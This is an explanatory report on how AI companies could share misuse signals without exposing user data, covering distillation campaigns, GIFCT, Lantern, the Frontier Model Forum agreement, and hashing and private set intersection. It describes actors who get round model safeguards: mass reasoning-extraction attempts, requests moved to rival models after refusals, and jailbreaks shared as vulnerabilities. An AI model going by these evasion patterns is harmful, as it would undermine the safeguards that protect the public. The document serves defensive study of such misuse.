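# Sharing misuse signals between AI companies without sharing user data

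## What AI companies see of misuse and what they could share

Companies that offer AI models as online services watch those services for misuse such as fraud, hacking and covert propaganda. When OpenAI finds someone running a scam through ChatGPT, it closes the accounts, and Anthropic does the same with its model Claude. Neither company can see what the same person does on the other's service. A misuse signal is information that may help another company find misuse on its own service, such as a code computed from a file, an email address, or a description of how a group of accounts behaves. AI companies already share some signals, both directly and through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The main difficulty is sharing signals without also handing over the conversations and identities of users, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

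The largest published cases concern distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) distilled Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. They used proxy services, which resell access to AI models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

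A single request provided almost no evidence of misuse. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, which many honest customers might write. It became evidence only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. If the developers had divided their requests evenly among five providers, each provider would have had only a fifth as many requests in which to detect the pattern.

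Still, the volume of 16 million exchanges alone gave Anthropic a lot to work with, so the campaigns are better evidence of how many accounts one actor can control than of how much companies need each other's data. Anthropic's later report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool, and some of the accounts it used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

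### One actor on several services

The clearest public case of misuse spread across different companies' models is a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a China-based studio. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas posing as real people on these apps and talking with at least 25,000 users. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the personas. A small model from another developer suggested replies for real people the studio had hired to make the apps convincing, and an image-editing model produced profile pictures. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play product, and no single exchange showed the deception. Whoever ran the image model presumably saw even less. Anthropic passed its findings to the other companies.

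When one company's safeguards block a request, users can also take it to another company's model. Anthropic describes a platform for life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude. The platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. It also reached Claude partly through a service that keeps no copies of conversations, which left less to investigate afterwards. Staff at Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's best-protected public model. They turned to a rival American company's leading model and used an older Claude model to grade its answers.

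OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user, probably in Russia, who wrote articles about African politics with ChatGPT and asked it for image prompts to use in Google's Gemini. That investigation began with a lead from Meta. Another user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The user's reports also mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen models running on the operators' own machines. Sharing between companies would not help there, because no provider sees the requests.

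OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian propaganda operation that also tried to make videos with other companies' tools. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to refine automated phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) and meant to run it on DeepSeek. OpenAI also confirmed to Axios that an actor it had disrupted was one Anthropic had recently flagged.

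That list is short, and both sides have confirmed few of the cases. It includes the actor in the Axios story, some of the distillation campaigns, and a Kenyan operation that produced political posts in batches of 50. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI tipped it off about returning offenders on ChatGPT. In other cases, one company saw part of an operation and inferred the rest. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts promoting a supposed institute of experts. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* noted that OpenAI's models had not produced the text on the institute's website. OpenAI therefore could not see much of that operation.

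OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described the use of several models as increasingly frequent among the actors OpenAI bans, but its summary of the trend gave no rate. The published cases are a poor sample because they include only actors that a company noticed, and miss any who divided the work so well that every part looked innocent. Companies often learned of the other models because the user mentioned them in conversation or pasted in their output. The best evidence of work across several services is therefore in users' conversations, which companies have most reason to keep to themselves.

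### Four kinds of signal

Content, meaning the images, files and prompts themselves, is the most revealing thing a company could share, and it can expose people other than the suspect. Some of the distillation traffic consisted of conversations that Chinese developers had taken from their own users and fed into Claude. These contained names, email addresses, company data and working passwords, all of which a company would have passed on by forwarding "the attacker's prompts". Content is also easy to change, since anyone can reword a prompt or re-save a picture. One suspected Russian espionage group had AI agents that rebuilt its malicious software whenever a security product detected it. Automated operations do repeat some content, as when Alibaba's system inserted a fixed prompt into every request. But repetition doesn't prove harm, since the Kenyan operator used the same template, word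 for word, to advertise shops.

Identifiers, such as email addresses, phone numbers, payment details and IP addresses, point directly to a person. They helped Anthropic link DeepSeek's accounts, some of which shared payment methods. But a determined actor can easily replace them. Alibaba's accounts used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, and the operator of the life-science platform returned within days of being banned and later used new identities. An identifier can also belong to a victim. A hacker who attacked European political parties worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use an AI service. To the provider, such activity appears to come from the key's rightful owner. If the provider had shared that owner's details as a misuse signal, other companies might have banned the victim of the theft.

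Behaviour covers timing, volume and repetition. An outsider learns little about anyone's private life from being told that 300 accounts sent near-identical requests at the same hours. A full log of one person's activity over several months is a greater privacy risk, because a second company could compare it with its own logs and perhaps pick out the same person. Changing behaviour is usually harder for the actor than changing an email address. A distiller, for example, cannot simply ask for fewer answers, because it needs a large number of them. But it can disguise the pattern. Moonshot spread its requests over several types of account, which made the campaign harder for Anthropic to recognise as one operation.

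Written descriptions explain how an operation works without listing its accounts or messages. If the writer is careful, they reveal the least about ordinary users. Anthropic, for example, left the countries and institutions out of its biology cases because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. Descriptions also stay useful, because an actor can escape one only by working differently. But using them takes work, because software cannot look up a paragraph in a database of accounts. An investigator at the receiving company has to read the description, decide what to search for and check the results, as Anthropic did with OpenAI's Kenyan tip.

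### Matching without exchanging the data

Companies can use hashes, which are short strings computed from data, to automate much of the comparison of content and identifiers. One company computes a file's hash and shares it without sharing the file. Another computes hashes of its own files in the same way and looks for a match.

The type of hash determines which inputs count as the same. A cryptographic hash changes completely when the input changes at all, so it matches only identical inputs. For example, "Send the money today" and "Send the money today." have unrelated cryptographic hashes because only the second has a full stop. This exact matching suits data such as email addresses, where a small difference means a different address.

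Similarity matching requires hashes that change only a little when the input does. Perceptual hashes do this for images and videos that still look the same after changes, and fuzzy hashes do it for files with altered parts. Locality-sensitive hashes are a broader family, built so that similar inputs are more likely than dissimilar ones to get equal or close values. Prompt fingerprints apply the same idea to prompts with similar meanings. Many of these methods produce strings of bits and compare them by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. For example, 10110100 and 10010110 have a Hamming distance of 2 because they differ in the third and seventh positions. The people running the system choose a threshold, perhaps 2 for strings this short, and treat any distance at or below it as a match.

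Evasion means changing an item so that it no longer matches its hash or fingerprint. A collision occurs when two different items have the same hash, or hashes close enough to count as a match. With exact matching, changing one character is enough to evade detection, but accidental collisions under a sound cryptographic hash are so unlikely that designers ignore them. In a similarity system, raising the distance threshold makes evasion harder and collisions more common.

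Sharing codes can also put privacy at risk through re-identification, which means working out which person or content a code was made from. A hash of something guessable, like a phone number, is vulnerable to this. Similarity hashes carry an extra risk because similar inputs produce similar codes, so each code necessarily retains some information about its input.

A false positive is a match that flags an innocent account or item. Collisions cause some false positives, but they can also occur when the technology works perfectly. For example, someone who receives a scam message might paste it into a chatbot to ask whether it is genuine, and that text would match the scammer's exactly.

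### Whom the design has to withstand

An honest but curious member of a sharing scheme follows the rules and learns whatever it can from the data it receives. AI companies compete for the same customers, so a rival's account list would be valuable to them even if none of the accounts were involved in misuse.

A member who submits false entries, whether maliciously or carelessly, can get innocent people flagged by every other member. Something similar already happens on social media. The Chinese user in OpenAI's report described operators filing thousands of complaints against a dissident's posts, and sometimes backing false reports with fabricated screenshots, to make platforms restrict their targets. If such a deception fooled one member, a shared database would spread the false entry to the rest.

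An outsider could also obtain the database through theft or a leak. AI companies are already targets. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal actor that attacked roughly thirty of them in about four days. The system's designers have to assume that an outsider may one day have the stored codes and plenty of time to study them.

The actor being sought will also try to learn what gets caught. One AI developer sent Claude more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. An actor who could tell which items produced a match could learn from the shared database in the same way. That actor could even be a member, since the distillation campaigns came from AI developers, which might apply to join.

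### Why a good test can be wrong most of the time

As an illustration, suppose a service has 1 million accounts, 100 of them malicious, and a matching test flags 90% of the malicious accounts and 0.1% of the innocent ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious accounts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent accounts | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

Of roughly 1,090 flagged accounts, only 90 are malicious, so a company that banned every match would ban about eleven innocent customers for each offender. This happens because the base rate, the share of all accounts that are malicious, is so low that even a tiny error rate flags far more innocent accounts than malicious ones. For even half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

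The same test does much better on a group already under suspicion. If 1,000 of the million accounts were malicious, it would produce about 900 true matches and 1,000 false ones. Requiring a second signal helps even more, at least in theory. With the original 100 malicious accounts, two independent tests of this quality would both flag 81 of them and about one innocent account.

Independent signals are hard to find, though. Customers of the same proxy service may share an IP address, a payment method and a pattern of activity, and Anthropic found one reseller's account serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. Two signals that agree about such an account may both be detecting the reseller.

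## How existing sharing programmes work

Two large programmes already let technology companies check their own services against signals from other companies. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit whose members are technology companies, runs a database of hashes of terrorist content. The Tech Coalition, an industry association that combats online child sexual abuse, runs Lantern, which shares information about accounts as well as files. In both programmes, the company that finds a match reviews it and decides under its own rules whether to act. A false entry can therefore waste reviewers' time on many services, but it should not get anyone banned unless a reviewer repeats the mistake.

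The only one of these programmes built for AI companies is an agreement between the members of the Frontier Model Forum. It is newer than the others, and its members have published much less about how it works.

### GIFCT's database of terrorist content

Suppose a video service that belongs to GIFCT finds a terrorist group's propaganda film. The service computes a hash of the film, checks that the film fits the categories members have agreed on, and adds the hash to the database with a label describing the content. It does not share the film or any information about the person who uploaded it. When someone later uploads a file to another member's service, that service hashes the file and automatically compares the result with the database. If there is a match, an employee reviews the file and decides what to do. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, adding a hash triggers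 no automatic action on another member's service.

The second company already has the file, so its reviewer needs nothing from the first. This is the main privacy advantage of sharing hashes, and it applies only when both companies hold copies of the same content. GIFCT also says its hashes cannot be turned back into the original content, a claim researchers have tested for some perceptual hashes.

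At the end of 2025 the database contained about 2.4 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts taken from PDF files. There are roughly six hashes per item, probably because GIFCT counts images and videos as distinct only if they look different. Cropping a video, adding a logo or saving it at lower quality creates a file that looks much the same but can have a different hash, and members may add hashes for many such copies. Members may also compute several types of hash from one file because their matching software differs.

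The size of the database is a poor guide to how much terrorist material exists, because a single widely copied video can add more hashes than thousands of obscure ones. The clearest example is the video that the killers released after an attack in Udaipur, India, in June 2022. The database contains 119,764 hashes labelled with that attack, about 5% of the total, and most of them are presumably altered copies and extracts of the same footage.

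When an attacker films the violence, GIFCT's board can declare an incident, and members then add hashes of the footage to the database while people are still spreading it. Members had added 6,652 hashes from a December 16, 2025 stabbing in Odintsovo, near Moscow, by the end of that year. GIFCT activated its incident procedures 14 times in 2025, but only two of those cases involved sharing hashes of an attacker's footage. Another type of activation covers attackers who had a significant online presence but produced no footage. The database can't help in those cases because there is no file to hash, but GIFCT can still help members share information.

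GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, five of which offered AI services. Anthropic joined that year. A member must complete a separate information-sharing agreement before it can connect to the database. GIFCT names 23 companies and services that have connected or are connecting. The list does not include Anthropic or any of the other six companies that joined in 2025, including TikTok and Roblox, so Anthropic's absence may mean only that it is new.

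It is also unclear how much an AI company would gain from connecting to the database. The database could help the company recognise a known propaganda image that a user uploads to a chatbot. It could do little about propaganda the model generates, because new content has no earlier copy to match. The database also holds only 200 texts, so there is almost nothing to compare with a prompt.

GIFCT publishes the number of hashes in its database, their labels and the number linked to each attack, but not how many matches members find or how many of those matches are wrong. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the database's growth of about 123,500 hashes in 2025 led members to remove more terrorist content.

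### Hash lists for child abuse images

Companies also use hashes to find known images and videos of child sexual abuse. Two organisations outside the industry maintain the best-known lists. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit organisation, receives companies' reports through its CyberTipline. Its staff review images and videos and supply companies with hashes of confirmed abuse material. NCMEC also runs a separate list to which companies contribute their own hashes. At the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, analysts assess images, grade their severity and supply the hashes to member companies. Companies check uploads against all these lists much as GIFCT members do, but specialists rather than other companies decide what goes on the lists that NCMEC and the IWF review. This is particularly useful because companies cannot simply send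 each other the images to settle a doubtful case.

### Lantern and the sharing of account data

Hash lists cannot identify an adult who befriends children in a game and then persuades them to move to a messaging app. There may be no known file on either service to match. The Tech Coalition launched Lantern in 2023 to let companies share information about such behaviour as well as files.

A company that finds child exploitation on its service first acts against it and reports any crime to the authorities. It can then upload signals to Lantern, with at least one tag describing the type of abuse. Other companies search these signals for leads to abuse on their own services. If they find something, they investigate, decide whether it breaks their rules, and can report whether the signal was useful. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, Lantern does not facilitate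 automated enforcement.

The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a case that began when police asked Meta for information about a man who was sharing abuse material. Meta found signs of a network that paid for access to children, reported it to NCMEC and uploaded signals to Lantern. The payments company Block used them to find 18 connected Cash App accounts. Microsoft found several linked Xbox accounts. According to the Tech Coalition, Block would have struggled to connect the payments with child abuse without Meta's information, since a payment record contains little besides names, dates and amounts.

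An image hash would have been of little use to Block, so Lantern carries several kinds of signal. Content signals include hashes, web addresses and offenders' code words. Incident signals include email addresses, usernames and reports of behaviour such as repeated unwanted contact with children. Lantern therefore moves data about users between companies, which GIFCT's hash database is designed to avoid.

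Account data made up a small part of the 983,602 signals that companies uploaded in 2025:

| Type of signal | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Web addresses | 141,923 | 574,702 |
| Hashes | 101,285 | 369,230 |
| Account information | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 367 | 32,729 |
| Total | 296,336 | 983,602 |

Account information was less than 1% of all signals in 2025, but it made up 2,283 of the 2,375 signals about grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse them. It also made up 1,173 of the 1,215 signals about sextortion, which means threatening to publish sexual images unless the victim pays or sends more. Companies have so far relied almost entirely on identifiers for abuse that consists of behaviour rather than files. An AI company looking for a group of scammers would face much the same problem, because scamming is also behaviour.

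A small trial in 2024 suggests that sharing identifiers can work well when companies choose them carefully. One company noticed that offenders kept creating new accounts, posting abuse material and telling people to contact them under particular usernames on another company's service. It sent those usernames directly to the other company, which investigated and took action against 73.5% of them. The Tech Coalition does not say how many usernames the trial covered. Because the offenders had advertised these accounts themselves, the result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary email address would lead to an offender.

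Many of the shared hashes match only identical files. In 2024, 68,747 of the 101,285 hashes were hashes of videos computed with MD5, an old cryptographic hash. The rest were perceptual hashes of images, computed with PDQ and PhotoDNA.

#### How signals reach investigators

Lantern runs on ThreatExchange, a platform that Meta built for organisations to share information about threats and provides to the programme for free. Participants can search it through a web page or connect their own software to it. In 2025, only five of Lantern's 31 participants had connected their software, while 22 used the web page and four had not finished setting up access. The web page is practical for an investigator with a few suspicious usernames, but it seems a poor way to use hundreds of thousands of hashes. The Tech Coalition plans to help companies with large sets of hashes and web addresses, and to get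 more of them to connect their software.

Lantern limits who can join and who can contribute or receive signals. Banks and payment companies can receive signals but cannot contribute them. A company can limit a signal it shares to selected recipients. If the suspected offender is a child, the Tech Coalition helps the company share the information only with the service directly involved. Police, governments, charities and researchers cannot join.

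Some participants in Lantern mostly receive signals. Fifteen companies uploaded signals in 2025, up from eight the year before. Lantern has since grown to 35 participants, and the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* lists OpenAI among them.

AI companies still seem to play a small part in the programme. Companies shared 5,641 signals about AI-generated abuse material in 2025, up from 327 in 2024. All were web addresses from social media companies, and most led to apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The growth in keywords and AI prompts could matter more to AI companies, since a prompt that produced abuse material on one model may work on another. But the Tech Coalition counts prompts together with keywords, so the number of prompts is not public. In 2026 it planned to start a working group for participants that offer AI services.

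### What Lantern's results measure

The Tech Coalition also counts the accounts, web addresses and pieces of content that companies acted against after using Lantern. The figures up to the end of 2023 in the table below are the programme's published totals minus the figures for later years.

| | To end of 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Signals uploaded | 768,044 | 296,336 | 983,602 |
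| Accounts acted against | 30,989 | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses removed or blocked | 389 | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content acted against | 1,293 | 7,048 | 17,778 |
| Companies enrolled at year end | 12 | 26 | 31 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of signals more than tripled while the number of accounts fell by 69%. The Tech Coalition gives no specific reason for the fall, but notes that yearly figures reflect changes in patterns of abuse and in how companies use signals and track the results. Elsewhere in its 2025 report, it mentions a decline in account information as a problem to fix. That decline, from 52,761 pieces to 6,941, probably explains some of the fall in accounts, because companies can find an account more directly from a username than from a web address.

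Missing reports are a less likely explanation for the fall, since 26 companies reported results for 2025 and only ten did for 2024. But the Tech Coalition publishes totals only for the whole programme. If one large company produced most of the 2024 figure and then changed its procedures, that change alone could account for the fall.

In 2025 companies acted against more than four accounts for every piece of account information uploaded that year. One signal can lead to a whole network, as in Block's case, and investigators can also use web addresses, hashes and signals from earlier years. Dividing accounts by signals therefore does not give a success rate. The figures also do not show the number of offenders, since one person may have many accounts.

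The most important missing figure is the number of errors. The Tech Coalition does not publish how many signals investigators checked and dismissed, or how many accounts companies restored after an appeal. The published figure of 31,504 offenders' accounts therefore doesn't show whether companies made almost no mistakes or also banned thousands of innocent people. The true number of actions may also be higher than the published one, because companies report results voluntarily.

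It is also hard to know what companies would have found on their own. The figures exclude action by the company that uploaded the signal, and the Tech Coalition presents the rest as something companies would not have achieved without Lantern. But they might have found some of these accounts later anyway. In a sextortion case from Brazil, Meta's signals led Roblox and Discord to new accounts and to some they had already removed. The Tech Coalition wants companies to start recording such overlaps. It also wants them to share more recent events, because old signals often concern abuse that the recipient has already dealt with.

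### The agreement between AI companies

The Frontier Model Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement covering three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent.
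- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. Members can share information about possible attackers, their methods and technical signs of an attack.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could help cause large-scale harm, for example by making it easier to develop biological weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks.

The agreement mainly covers risks to national security and public safety. It probably does not cover the dating-app network that Anthropic found, or most ordinary fraud, unless the people responsible also attacked the models themselves. AI companies can still warn each other directly about such cases, as OpenAI did with the Kenyan operation.

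The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses. Members may use what they receive to detect threats, monitor for misuse, prepare for incidents, improve safeguards and fix weaknesses in their own systems. They may also use it to test models, develop them more safely, do safety research and write internal safety policies. For instance, a company that receives jailbreaks collected by a rival may test its own model against them. Without such limits, companies would have good reason to withhold information that could help a competitor build a better product.

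One permitted use is profiling the people or groups behind an attack, which suggests that members expect to share information about particular actors as well as about weaknesses in models. But the Forum has not described a shared database of accounts like Lantern's, or any automatic matching. The published categories could equally cover technical reports or conversations between security teams.

The Forum describes the first year in general terms. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests about biology and hacking whose purpose could be legitimate or harmful. In May it added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety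 and security improvements across member firms", but it did not name any of these improvements or any attacker that a member had stopped. Lantern's published cases, though selective, show which company learned what from whom.

The Forum intends to include other leading AI companies and is looking at ways to share with governments. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a US congressional subcommittee that sharing channels should favour a small amount of useful information over a large amount of noise. Lantern's experience in 2025 gives that advice some support, because signals tripled while account actions fell.

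### Sharing signs of distillation

Distillation is the first type of misuse for which AI companies have publicly acknowledged ongoing sharing of technical data. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was sharing "technical indicators" with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Two months later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation. The report relied on people familiar with the matter.

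Distillation through fraudulent accounts seems to fit the agreement's category of unauthorised access. Meserole presents it as a security problem because the copied model can acquire the original's hacking abilities without its safeguards. But AI companies also have a commercial reason to cooperate, since they lose money when a competitor copies their models. This commercial interest makes the limits on use more important here than for a shared warning about biological weapons, and it raises antitrust questions.

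In September 2026, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI gave a stronger reason to compare data. The agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, and listed versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok that DeepSeek used. They said the Chinese companies spread their work over several providers to avoid detection and to get the best abilities of each model. The agencies recommend comparing activity across AI developers, cloud platforms and aggregators, which are services that offer many companies' models through one connection.

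This is broader evidence of work across several services than the individual cases AI companies have published. It also shows a gap in the Forum's membership. Grok's developer was not among the six members that Meserole listed in June 2026, so an exchange limited to the Forum would miss any part of a campaign aimed at Grok. Three members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also run large cloud platforms. The agencies' recommendation would also bring in aggregators, a separate group that can hide a customer's details from the AI developer.

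The most important details for users' privacy are not public. The Forum's statements between March 2025 and May 2026 do not give the format or number of shared signals, how long recipients keep them, or whether they include data about individual users. Anthropic has not explained what its technical indicators contain. In computer security, technical indicators are usually things like IP addresses, web domains and hashes of malicious files.

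Companies could share some signs of distillation, such as a repeated prompt and its timing, without identifying any account. But Anthropic relied partly on data attached to requests, which let it trace some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. Investigators may well need to compare such details to confirm that two companies are dealing with the same actor. It is unknown whether they already do so through the Forum. In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, announced that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. His remarks, as reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), gave no details about user data.

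### The programmes side by side

| Programme | What companies share or receive | Who may join | Does user data move between companies? | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFCT's database | Hashes of terrorist images, videos and PDF texts, with labels | Technology companies that meet GIFCT's criteria and complete an information-sharing agreement | No, according to GIFCT | Number of hashes and items, labels, many of the connected companies; no count of matches or errors |
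| NCMEC and IWF lists | Hashes of child abuse images and videos | Companies that arrange access with NCMEC or the IWF | The lists contain hashes, not account details | General descriptions and statistics; the hashes stay private |
| Lantern | Hashes, web addresses, keywords, AI prompts, account details and incident reports | Technology companies and financial institutions that pass a review; financial institutions only receive | Yes | Signals by type, reported enforcement actions, selected cases; no count of errors |
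| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities; reportedly also signs of distillation | The Forum's six members, with plans to include other AI companies | Unknown | Categories, permitted uses and general results; no volumes or formats |

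## Matching exact identifiers: hashes and private set intersection

Suppose two AI companies each have a list of email addresses from accounts they banned for fraud. They want to know which addresses are on both lists without showing each other the rest. The simplest method is to write all the addresses in the same form, for example in lowercase, and then exchange cryptographic hashes of them. The same method works for phone numbers and IP addresses.

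A curious company can sometimes work out the inputs behind the unmatched hashes, even though they look like random characters and nobody can run a cryptographic hash function backwards. It can hash every address or number it can think of and look for the results in the other company's list. This dictionary attack works whenever there are few enough possible inputs to try.

### Why plain hashes fail

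There are 10 billion ten-digit numbers, so a computer that calculates 1 billion hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds. It can try all 4.3 billion possible addresses under IPv4, the older but still common form of IP address, in less than five seconds. An attacker can also calculate the hashes once and store them. In *Anonymity, Consent, And Other Noble Lies*, Reardon, Egelman and colleagues (2026) stored every possible North American phone number beside its hash in a table of about 420 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

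Real attacks can be slower than this arithmetic suggests. In *All the Numbers are US*, Hagen, Weinert and colleagues (2021) studied how messaging apps find which of a user's contacts also use the service. Some apps send the company hashes of the contacts' phone numbers. The researchers counted about 118 billion possible mobile numbers worldwide and tried them all on a machine with two graphics processors. In theory the machine could calculate 9.5 billion hashes a second, but standard password-cracking software reached only about 105 million. Even so, it reversed a million hashes in about 16 hours. The researchers then built a 24-gigabyte rainbow table, a compressed store of precomputed answers. With it, a desktop computer reversed more than 99.99% of hashes in an average of 52 milliseconds each.

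Hashed email addresses can often be reversed by guessing, even though nobody has a complete list of addresses. People choose addresses they can remember, often based on their names, and many addresses have leaked. Reardon and colleagues obtained about 6 million hashed addresses from four data brokers. They reversed 42% using 1.65 billion addresses from leaked databases they had found online in an hour or two. The operator of Have I Been Pwned, a website that tracks such leaks, had a larger collection and recognised 88% of the 1.1 million hashes he could check. A team of password-cracking researchers reversed 97% of the full set within days.

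Princeton CITP's *Four cents to deanonymize* describes companies that reverse hashed email addresses for a fee, so attackers don't need to do it themselves. Marx, Zimmer and colleagues (2018) had already tested the weakness on personal data in *Hashing of personally identifiable information is not sufficient*. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, describes hashing as one of several tools for tracking identifiable users. An AI company that sent a rival a list of hashed addresses should therefore assume that the rival could read nearly all of them.

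### Salts and secret keys

Websites protect stored passwords by adding a salt, which is a random value, to each password before hashing it. Because every password has a different salt, an attacker cannot use a ready-made table of hashes and has to start again for each one. Salts also prevent matching, because two companies that add different salts to the same email address get unrelated hashes. If they agree on one salt for all addresses, matching works again, but anyone who knows the salt can build a new table.

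A deliberately slow hash function, such as Argon2, slows down guessing. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) uses Argon2 with settings that require about 0.7 seconds and 256 megabytes of memory per hash. At that speed, a single computer would need about 220 years to try 10 billion phone numbers, but 10,000 computers would need only about eight days. The delay might deter a thief, but it would be a weak defence against an AI company with large data centres.

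The members of a sharing scheme could instead agree on a secret key and mix it into every hash. A thief who steals the hashes but not the key then cannot test guesses. Every member still can, because every member has the key, so the list is not protected from an honest but curious rival. One careless member can also leak the key, which removes everyone's protection against outsiders.

Keeping the codes away from the members can reduce that risk. In *On Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting*, Melis, Pyrgelis and De Cristofaro (2018) tested a system in which organisations share a key and send their coded data to a central party that does not have the key. The central party can find matches but cannot guess what the codes stand for. With 1,000 organisations, each needed less than a tenth of a second of computing. But the protection disappears if the central party cooperates with any member,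 since together they have both the codes and the key.

Alternatively, a third party could hold the key and compute the codes itself. Members could then no longer test guesses on their own computers and would have to send each one to the key holder, which could limit the number of requests. In the simplest version, though, members also send the key holder their real email addresses, so it sees everything the companies wanted to hide from each other.

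### Getting a code without revealing the address

An oblivious pseudorandom function solves that last problem. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn an input into a code that looks random to anyone without the key. It is "oblivious" when the key holder can help compute the code without seeing the input.

A common version uses exponents. The member hashes an email address x to get a number, H(x), raises it to a random exponent r, and sends the result, H(x)ʳ, to the key holder. The key holder raises this to its secret exponent k and sends back H(x)ʳᵏ. The member then removes r, which leaves H(x)ᵏ, the finished code. The protocol uses a kind of arithmetic in which raising a number to an exponent is easy but working out the exponent from the result is practically impossible, so the member never learns k. The key holder sees only H(x)ʳ, in which r disguises H(x).

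Two members who do this with the same address get the same code and can compare it. The key holder still has to be trustworthy, because it could test guesses if it ever got hold of the finished codes. It sees only disguised numbers, so it can count a member's requests but can't tell whether they are honest or whether the member is guessing, for example by trying one phone number after another.

### Private set intersection

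Private set intersection lets two companies find their common items without a third party. In the standard Diffie-Hellman version, named after two inventors of modern cryptography, each company has its own secret exponent:

1. Company A hashes each of its addresses, raises the result to its secret exponent a, and sends H(x)ᵃ to Company B.
2. Company B raises each value to its own secret exponent b and returns H(x)ᵃᵇ in the same order.
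3. Company B also hashes its own addresses, raises them to b, and sends H(y)ᵇ to Company A.
4. Company A raises these values to a, which gives H(y)ᵇᵃ, and looks for values that appear in both lists.

The order of the exponents makes no difference, so an address on both lists produces the same final value. For example, suppose an address hashes to 3, a is 4, b is 7, and the companies keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Company A calculates 3⁴, which is 81, and sends the remainder, 12. Company B raises 12 to the power of 7 and gets 16. If Company B has the same address, it calculates 3⁷ and sends the remainder, 2. Company A raises 2 to the power of 4 and also gets 16. An address that hashes to 4 would end up as 2, so it would not match. Real systems use much larger numbers or points on an elliptic curve, so that nobody can find the exponents by trial and error.

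Company A now knows which of its addresses are on Company B's list. For the rest of that list, it has only values raised to b, and it can't test guesses against them on its own because it doesn't know b. Company B learns how many addresses Company A has, but not what they are or which ones matched, unless Company A tells it. If Company B shuffles the values before returning them in the second step, Company A learns only the number of matches. Two companies could use that number to decide whether a closer comparison is worthwhile.

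Speed should not be a problem for lists of banned accounts. Using a related protocol, Melis and colleagues compared two lists of 4,000 items in 1.24 seconds and transferred about 2 megabytes. The time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the lists, so comparing lists of 24,000 items, the number of fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's first distillation report, might take seven or eight seconds. Each pair of companies has to run its own comparison, so the six members of the Frontier Model Forum would need only 15. A group of 1,000 organisations would need almost half a million, which Melis and colleagues estimated would take each organisation about 16 minutes of computing.

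### Google's Password Checkup

Comparing two lists of banned accounts finds only people both companies have already caught. To find new misuse, a company would have to check its current customers, and each new customer who signs up, against another company's list. Google has run a similar service, Password Checkup, which warns people when they log in to a website with a username and password that criminals have stolen and published.

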